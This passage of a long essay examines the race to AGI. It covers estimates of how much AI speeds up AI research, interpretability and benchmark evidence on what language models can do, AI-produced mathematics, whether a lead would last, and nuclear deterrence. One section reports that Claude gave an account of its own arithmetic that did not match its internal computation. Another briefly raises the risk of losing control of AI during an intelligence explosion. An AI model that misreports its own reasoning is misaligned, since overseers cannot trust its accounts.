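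METR's result surprised many people, partly because METR had expected diminishing returns to make any large acceleration difficult. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Anthropic had published an estimate about six weeks before METR's report that put the speedup with Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.5 times or more.

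METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. If that is right, the pace could rise again as AI takes over more of the research. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in this finding.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, lists METR's reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too low or too high. The acceleration may be greater than METR thinks because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because Anthropic's index has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become. It may be smaller because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

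The next few generations of models should help show which case is right. If the pace keeps rising while headcount and computing power grow as before, λ is probably greater than β, at least for now. If the pace falls back, the cause could be harder problems, a shortage of chips, or a deliberate delay such as the waiting periods Amodei has proposed. To tell these causes apart, outsiders would need the data on bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted.

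## Whether learning to predict text limits what a model can do

"It only predicts the next word" accurately describes how developers score a language model in the first stage of training, but not what the network computes to get a good score. Suppose the training text includes the line "4,183 × 2,917 = 12,201,811". A network that has learned only that digits follow an equals sign gives the right digit a probability of about 0.1 each time and receives a penalty of about 2.3 per digit. A network that can multiply receives almost no penalty. Training therefore favours learning to multiply, provided that the network is large enough to do it and the training process finds a way.

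The network may instead learn a simple trick. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (3 × 7 is 21, so this product ends in 1). A network that learned only this trick would get one digit right and guess the others. The training goal alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a general method or a collection of tricks. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internal state or test it on problems where the tricks fail.

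### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with each move written as the name of a square, such as A4. They did not give it the rules or describe the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of its own colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which change as the game goes on.

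The trained model chose an illegal move only about once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers also trained a version without the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible. When they tested it on those games, it still chose an illegal move about twice in 10,000 attempts.

They then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the numbers inside the model whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe applied to a model with random parameters. But the model might have stored only a list of moves, from which the probe reconstructed the board. To test this, the researchers changed the model's internal numbers so that the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions switched to the moves that would be legal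 on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. The model was evidently using an internal representation of the board to predict moves.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe, one that only adds up weighted numbers, can read the board if it classifies discs as "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). All seven learned similar features of the board, which the researchers could match to the real layout with up to 99 percent accuracy without labelled examples.

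The original model, called Othello-GPT, shows that learning to predict can produce an internal model of whatever generates the data. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the list of moves completely determines an Othello position, while ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes and is sometimes false. A chatbot might model some subjects well, such as chess, and others poorly, such as plumbing.

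The experiment also shows a limit of learning by prediction. The games consisted of legal moves chosen at random, so predicting them did not require learning how to win. DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, learned strategy because its training rewarded winning. The first stage of a language model's training differs in the same way from the later reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

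### Rhymes, sums and a workspace

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers looked for similar structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. Their summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, explains that models learn strategies during training that their developers don't design. The researchers traced how features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, contributed to an answer. They then suppressed or added features to check whether these had the effects they seemed to have.

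In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". A model that writes one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. Next-token training can produce this ability because information the network computes early can improve its later predictions.

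To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to compute its last digit, and together they gave 95. This method is more general than remembering the sum, but it isn't the one children learn at school. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it gave the school explanation about carrying the one. Its training text contains many such explanations but no record of the model's internal calculations. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reasons, whether someone uses it to argue that the model thinks or that it doesn't.

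In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Global workspace theory is the idea in neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it. The researchers found internal patterns in Claude that seem to have a similar role. They named these patterns the J-space after the Jacobian, the tool they used to find them, which is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.

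In Anthropic's example, once the pattern for "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally, with correct grammar and simple facts, but it lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The part of the model that still worked is fairly close to what critics mean by a stochastic parrot. The experiment suggests that Claude can write fluently without the patterns it needs for flexible reasoning. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, and a parrot-like mistake doesn't show that the model cannot reason.

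Neither study shows that a model reasons well in general. The 2025 methods captured only part of the computation, as *Language model mysteries revealed* notes, and researchers naturally write about the examples they can explain. Anthropic was also studying its own product, but it invited scrutiny from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026), and kept revising its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small part of the work on an open model, concludes that the findings demonstrate neither subjective experience in Claude nor its absence.

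### Failures that look like prediction

Sceptics have also run experiments. The three best known tested models that companies have since replaced, so the scores are out of date, but the designs are still a guide to what to test.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and four colleagues, starts from the idea that a system trained to predict common text should do best when the correct answer is common text. One test used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, yet GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

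The researchers still thought it remarkable that a system trained to predict words could decode a cipher at all. In 2024 they tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did best when the answer was common. An agent can now avoid the problem by writing a short program to decode the message. The bias toward common answers matters more where no program can find the answer, as in diagnosing a rare disease that resembles a common one.

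In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and in one version added a clause that had no effect on the answer. In a typical example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five. Such clauses lowered the accuracy of the worst model by about 65 percentage points and that of o1-preview, the best, by about 17.

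Picking the relevant numbers from many others is also a large part of office work, so newer tests of this work give some idea of how well later models do it. One test has questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts are independent, its average accuracy on a single attempt is at most 91 percent, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. That is far better than anything available in 2024, on much harder questions, but someone using the figures would still have to check them.

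Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), caused a bigger argument. It compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of N discs takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and ten take 1,023. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles, which the researchers called a fundamental limitation.

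*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human co-author says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objected to how the Apple study scored its puzzles. The models had to write out every move, and the longest solutions would not fit within their output limit. When asked instead for a program that would generate the moves, models could handle the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the scoring program marked models wrong for not solving them. The Comment also says that the length of a solution is a bad measure of its difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but little thought.

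The rebuttal succeeds against the claim of a fundamental limit, but it does not explain all of the study's results. One model solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needed 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing that needed only 11. Perhaps the crossing requires more searching, as the Comment suggests, or perhaps the training text includes far more solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. The study's results are consistent with either explanation. Giving the models the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped, which suggests that their difficulty lay in carrying out a long procedure without error. At 99.9 percent accuracy per move, a model would solve a ten-disc puzzle only 36 percent of the time.

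### Games without instructions

A better test of whether a model can handle something new would use problems it can't have seen. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind Chollet's puzzles, released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, find out what the controls do, guess the goal and reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. A model's score depends partly on how few actions it needs.

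No frontier model scored more than about 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Six months after the test's release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for that model on hidden games. All these scores come from the Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, so they can be compared directly.

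Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same hidden games with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only its own written notes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit within the model's input limit.

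| Model | Standard harness | With a harness that manages memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times higher (OpenAI's claim) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% (the harness developer's claim) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The claim about GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the one about Claude Opus 5 from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Both organisations wanted to promote their own software, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show a similar pattern. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7 percent in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent,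 although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which both came from the Standard harness.

Which score matters depends on the question. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under the Standard conditions, and Astra could not. But a company or an army would use whatever software made the model work best, so the higher score is more relevant to the race.

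Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3", to record what the objects did and which actions should come next. In a third setup, where it could run code, it wrote small programs that modelled a game and checked its predictions against what happened. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Astra could predict the results of its actions, at least in small worlds with fixed rules, which LeCun complains almost none of today's agents can do.

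Sceptics can still object that the new games had a familiar format. ARC Prize had published sample games, so companies could practise on them and on imitations. Chollet's measure of intelligence counts such practice, along with all the text a model has learned from, as knowledge the model already had. By that standard, Astra's efficiency within a game is impressive, but we can infer little from it about how efficiently Astra learned to play such games in the first place. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but not AGI, because real situations are rarely so tightly bounded or predictable.

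### Proofs that nobody had written

Research mathematics offers a different test, because its problems have precise answers and the hardest may have no existing solution to copy. FrontierMath's most difficult set, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI released the original 50 problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Epoch later corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name solved 98 percent of these, or all but one. The changes to the set are too small to account for the increase.

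Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that someone already knows, but OpenAI has since claimed many new results. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that these problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Mathematicians often combine existing ideas into new proofs, and doing so is still an achievement, but a smaller one than OpenAI had implied.

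In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model worked on it for about 88 hours and that formalising and checking the result took another 17.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, which covered about one problem in eleven. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer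 science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

Most of these results still need independent checking, and the panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says the sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Mathematicians had only begun to look, so the 17 faulty manuscripts found do not establish a low error rate among the 722. Many of the papers come with proofs in Lean, but someone still has to check that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians care about.

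The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced, which is about 17 million lines long, has had this check. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and that separate programs then checked the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the statement and the proof, using an exported copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

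No training text could have included this proof, and a single wrong step would have made it fail. It is therefore strong evidence against the claims that models can only repeat what they have read and that accumulating errors spoil any long piece of work. But the proof took more than prediction. Reinforcement learning had improved the model, Lean could reject faulty steps, and Alpöge chose the general approach before Claude moved into mathematics he had not fully mastered. The Fields medallist James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands the proof.

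### What good scores leave out

In most jobs, unlike in these tests, people improve over months. A deployed model's parameters are fixed, so it can learn on the job only from notes or earlier conversations. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that this can work very well within a game. It would be harder over a year of work. An agent that wrote a page of notes each workday would end the year with about 250 pages. It would have to find the right page whenever it needed one, and an early mistake could mislead it for months. Some skills are also hard to put into notes.

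A recent robotics test illustrates this last problem. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model got five practice runs per task and could save instructions for later, and was then tested in rooms it had not seen. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. It could play a toy piano and move goods along a conveyor, and every model could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse. Grasping was the main difficulty. No model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack.

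These failures support LeCun's view that the physical world is harder for AI than language, though they may also be partly due to the equipment. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. When the researchers improved the control software, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes instead of nearly 17. As with ARC-AGI-3, the score depended partly on the software around the model.

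Long tasks on a computer are a more direct obstacle to automating office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests such tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent at 75 minutes. If we treat the score as a success rate, GPT-6 Astra would complete three such tasks in a row only about 38 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced it, and in November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed the newer model five points above GPT-6 Astra and second to Claude Fable 5.2. But the index averages many tests, so it gives little idea of how often a model will fail at one particular job.

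### Which objections survive

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general sceptical argument that a system trained to predict text can learn only surface patterns, and the studies of Claude make it unlikely that it is an isolated one. The claim that models fail whenever a problem differs from their training data is also now much too strong, at least for problems with clear rules and answers that a computer can check.

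Bender and Koller's argument about meaning is harder to test. They would say that a network with an internal representation of the board still has no relation to a real board, and no experiment on the network's internals can show whether understanding requires that relation. This question matters less for the race to build AGI, because most definitions of AGI don't require such a relation.

Marcus's complaint about unreliability still partly holds. Models now solve problems that he thought far beyond them, but they get ordinary office questions wrong often enough that someone has to check their answers. Chollet's point about learning efficiency has held up best, and it matters most for jobs that offer little practice material.

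Sceptics may also be right that next-token prediction alone would never have led to AGI, but the successes of 2026 came from models trained with reinforcement learning too, often with good memory software or a program to check their work. The open question for premise 1 is whether notes, tools and more training can make up for the fact that models don't learn on the job. If they can't, AI could keep producing new mathematics for years before it could replace an experienced office manager.

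## Whether a lead would last and bring dominance

A race to AGI is winner-take-all only if the first country to build it stays ahead, pulls further ahead, and can turn its lead into power over countries that resist. Each step could fail separately. A country might keep a large and growing lead and still be unable to dictate to a rival with nuclear weapons.

### How far behind the followers are

Measured gaps between the leading AI models and their closest followers are small. Epoch AI found in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In Stanford University's AI Index, the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart in March 2026. Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the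 U.S.–China AI Race*, a critique from the Asia Society, that the gap between the two countries' frontier models has fallen from 12–14 months to two or three months.

These figures differ partly because they compare different things. The best open model and the best Chinese model may not be the same, and a follower may be closer on some kinds of task than on others. The 2.7 percent gap is the hardest to interpret because the delay it represents depends on the test. On Epoch's capabilities index, where the best model scores 166 and the frontier gains 14 points a year, it would be about 4.5 points, or almost four months of progress. On a test that the best models have nearly mastered, it could represent a much longer delay.

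Graylin also cites the popularity of Chinese models as evidence. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. But he notes that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones, so their popularity is weak evidence of how capable they are.

Outsiders mostly test models that companies have released. Anthropic had several unreleased models when METR studied it in autumn 2026, and a company that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than public tests suggest. Countries with similar models can also have very different amounts of computing power. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China 15 percent. With equally good models,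 China could have run about a fifth as many copies as the United States.

### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what others publish. A follower who reads about a successful method can skip the experiments that failed. According to Graylin, Chinese companies usually publish detailed papers with their major models, and researchers in China write more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. American companies can therefore learn from China too. Cursor, an American company, built a coding model by further training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

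A follower can also use distillation, training its own model on a leading model's answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that this favours followers. Each further increase in data and computing power brings a smaller gain, so the leader needs more and more of both to advance, while the follower can learn from a model that already exists. Graylin doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress, given how much research Chinese scientists do themselves.

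Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that talent still moves between leading companies and countries. Theft can transfer even more, because a thief who copies a model's parameters gets the finished model without paying to train it. One influential scale rates a developer's security from 1 to 5, where 5 means it can resist the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. The general view is that AI companies are at 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no fix would get them to 4 or 5 within a few months.

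The United States might want to use the same methods. Jacob Stokes advises the American government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That advice makes sense only if a country that loses the race could still catch up.

People who favour racing can answer that a leader would close these routes once the stakes were high enough. It could stop publishing, restrict its staff and keep its best model away from customers, so that nobody could distill the model by querying it. These measures would cost the company revenue and make outside supervision harder, but a government that expected to win permanently might accept that.

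Theft would still be a threat, and it would matter more during an intelligence explosion than it does now. Stealing today's best model gains the thief a few months, while stealing an automated researcher would also let them make faster progress, if they had the chips to run it and people who knew how to use it. A breakthrough could therefore bring dominance only if the leader could defend it. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers a defensible breakthrough unlikely on either side.

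### What a four-month lead could become

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when automated research makes its progress ten times as fast, and the follower gets the same speed-up four months later. In those four months the leader makes 40 months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, while the follower makes four, so the lead grows from four months' worth of progress to 40.

What happens next depends on the follower's resources and on how long the fast progress lasts. If both continue at ten times the old pace, the follower remains behind by 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace, but it still reaches each of the leader's achievements four months later. If the follower has fewer chips and manages only five times the old pace, after a year it is 100 months' worth behind and is reaching achievements the leader reached ten months earlier.

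If the fast progress runs out, the lead shrinks again. Suppose the leader returns to its old pace after eight months because the remaining problems are much harder. A follower with the same speed-up reaches that point four months later, when the leader is ahead by only four months of progress at the old pace. The leader has a very large advantage for less than a year, so Aschenbrenner's claim that months could be decisive holds only if the leader acts in that time.

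METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was a doubling of the company's pace, far short of tenfold. At that pace, a four-month lead would equal eight months of progress for a follower that had not sped up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may require a very large lead, such as AI at level 30 against a rival's level 15, with no single step being decisive. They question the assumption, common among proponents of racing, that some level of AI gives its holder dominance over everyone with weaker AI. An intelligence explosion could produce a lead that large, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

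### How economic growth could widen the gap

Even without an intelligence explosion, a lead could grow through ordinary investment. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, analyses a contest between two economies. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself and its rival has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter.

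Let x be the leader's advantage in AI technology and z its advantage in deployment, meaning how widely its economy uses AI. While there are enough chips, and once any initial head start has faded,

dx/dt = a·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + b·z.

The numbers a and b are negative if each gap tends to close by itself as rivals copy the technology and adopt it. The number β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. If a and b are both negative, the gaps still grow whenever

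β·ρ > a·b.

If a and b are both −0.2 and the other two numbers are both 0.15, the gaps eventually shrink by about 5 percent a year. If the other two are instead both 0.25, the gaps grow by about 5 percent a year, so any initial lead, however small, eventually becomes large.

When chips are scarce, a different loop can take over. The leader earns more and spends some of the money on chips. With more chips, it can use more AI, improve its technology and earn still more. The shortage slows the leader but can slow a poorer rival more. The third possibility is that a is positive, so that better AI widens the technology gap directly. Sytsma treats this as the sign of an intelligence explosion.

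He ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about 20 percent of them, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, which means growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average about 30 percent richer.

| Loop | How the lead grows | Runs with a hundredfold gap |
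|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up the leader's AI research | 1,942 |
| Reinvestment in hardware | Income from AI pays for more chips | 80 |
| Development flywheel | Use improves AI, and better AI gets more use | 2 |

These counts depend heavily on the assumptions. Sytsma let the parameter a take any value from −0.3 to 0.5 with equal probability, so roughly five runs in eight started with an intelligence explosion built in. Nearly 80 percent of those runs produced a hundredfold gap, compared with only 5 or 6 percent of the others. He doesn't claim that dominance is likely in reality, and he says there is no empirical evidence for β or ρ. His results mainly show how much the outcome depends on whether better AI keeps widening the gap.

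That depends on how well the leader can protect its technology. To justify the top value of 0.5, Sytsma assumes that the follower cannot copy a quarter of the leader's extra software progress. If the follower could copy all of it, the leader's AI could improve explosively without widening the gap in this way.

A longer head start helped less than one might expect. Extending it from three to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 42 to 60 percent and hardly changed the share that converged. A country that believes these results should care more about whether its lead compounds than about gaining a few extra months.

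The follower can also try to break the loop. Sytsma tested a policy of restricting the leader's chips and slowing its research once the leader was five times as rich. At medium strength, the policy prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the runs without an intelligence explosion but in only 6 percent of those with one. Acting earlier worked better, and a follower that waited until it was sure it was losing for good would usually act too late.

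Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that developers keep it under control. He also assumes that the rate of catching up is fixed, although a country that falls far behind may try harder and has more to copy. He acknowledges that the gap could therefore become very large and then stop growing, rather than widen forever. He adds that economic dominance would not by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

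### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Turning a lead in AGI into dominance is hardest when the rival has nuclear weapons. An article in Lawfare argues that whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first.

Deterrence rests on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, formerly of the White House National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that this would limit even a country with a very large lead in AGI. They say that when Russia cares enough about an issue, it can take steps that raise the risk of nuclear war, which limits how much the United States can influence Russia.

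*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could remove this protection by the mid-2030s. In a disarming strike, the attacker must stop the defender from launching its missiles on warning, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, and intercept whatever survives. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that cost has been the main obstacle, and that AI could make the necessary weapons much cheaper to design and build.

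He suggests that radar satellites could detect the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions, and that laser satellites could find even stationary submarines at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which would reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and might make leaders less reluctant to attack.

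Even a very good strike could fail. If an attacker destroyed 95 percent of a defender's 500 warheads, 25 would remain. If each interception had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping all 25 would be only 7 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require each interception to succeed 99.6 percent of the time. Real failures would not be independent, since one undetected submarine carries many warheads.

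*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises similar doubts about what an early superintelligence could do. States can keep the computers that control their nuclear weapons off any outside network, which makes them very hard to hack. Tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads might remain. Proponents of racing can reply that a superintelligence might find a method no human has considered. Nobody can rule that out, but no government could fully test such a method beforehand.

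### What the weapons would take to build

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender can build missiles more cheaply than the attacker can stop them. The advantage would reverse if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts that AI could reduce military costs tenfold, which would make the two weapons cost the same.

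Even a tenfold reduction in costs would require savings throughout production. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and office costs made up roughly half to two thirds of their spending, and the rest went on making and launching their products. If AI removed all the research and office costs, total spending would fall by a factor of about two or three. Pimpale argues that production costs would fall as well, because suppliers also pay engineers. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

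The weapons would also take time to make, however clever their designs. A factory making ten interceptors a day would need about five and a half years to make 20,000, and rockets would then have to put them in orbit. Automated factories could shorten this, as Aschenbrenner expects, but they need electricity, materials and machinery. China may have the advantage here. Graylin reports that it adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined and accounts for 54 percent of new industrial robots. A country slightly behind in AI could therefore still turn it into weapons faster.

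Armed forces must also test new systems and train people to use them. According to Graylin, approving an AI model for America's most sensitive military networks can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that US forces planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 20-month-old model, because newer ones had not been approved in time. A four-month research lead is of little use to armed forces whose software is 20 months old. A government that expected to gain a decisive advantage would probably shorten these procedures, but it would then be planning a nuclear war with less-tested software.

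A rival would probably notice thousands of interceptors going into orbit. It could build more missiles, keep them ready for immediate launch, or sabotage the leader's AI projects. Pimpale thinks sabotage would have to come early, because a leader that already has much better AI may keep its advantage even if it loses a data centre. He is also doubtful about a treaty, since the leader would gain little from limiting its own weapons. If he is right, the rival has a reason to act years before the leader is ready to strike.

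### Power without surrender

Economic growth would give a leader its best chance of dominating without attacking a nuclear state directly. Sytsma calculates that if a country with 100 times its rival's income spent a tenth of that income on AI hardware, it would spend ten times the rival's entire output every year. Such a country could afford interceptors that cost ten times as much as the missiles they stop. In his runs with an intelligence explosion, however, a gap of this size took about ten years to develop on average. Military dominance by this route would need a lead that lasts for years, and the rival would know it was falling behind.

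Being far richer and better armed does not always bring control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all against much weaker opponents. These wars support a narrower conclusion than his, because in Iraq the United States quickly defeated the army but then failed to create the political order it wanted. A superior AI power might destroy a government but be unable to rule the country afterwards. Aschenbrenner would expect robots and AI surveillance to make occupation easier too, but they would have to work among people who were trying to defeat them.

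A partial advantage could still help a country win trade disputes, attract allies or spy on its rivals, all without provoking a nuclear response. Stokes likewise argues in the CNAS report that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. He describes five ways Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power, and follows the competition through four phases. If he is right, losing the race to AGI could weaken a country without leaving it permanently behind.

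Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use doubts of this kind to revise the prisoner's dilemma behind the racing view. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which is also the payoff when neither side races, and they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the danger. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But if the rival races, a state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it never does worse by racing as long as its choice doesn't affect the rival's. Their case against racing therefore still depends on their claim that one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

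## Whether China is racing for the same goal

American restraint can work only if China is not already determined to build AGI first. Most evidence suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy. But several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and they have talked about it more openly in 2026.

### A plan for using AI

China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025). In it, the State Council, China's central government, told every province and ministry to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it doesn't say how it will measure adoption. Its examples of smart devices include phones, cars and home appliances,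 so China could make a lot of progress towards these targets without better models.

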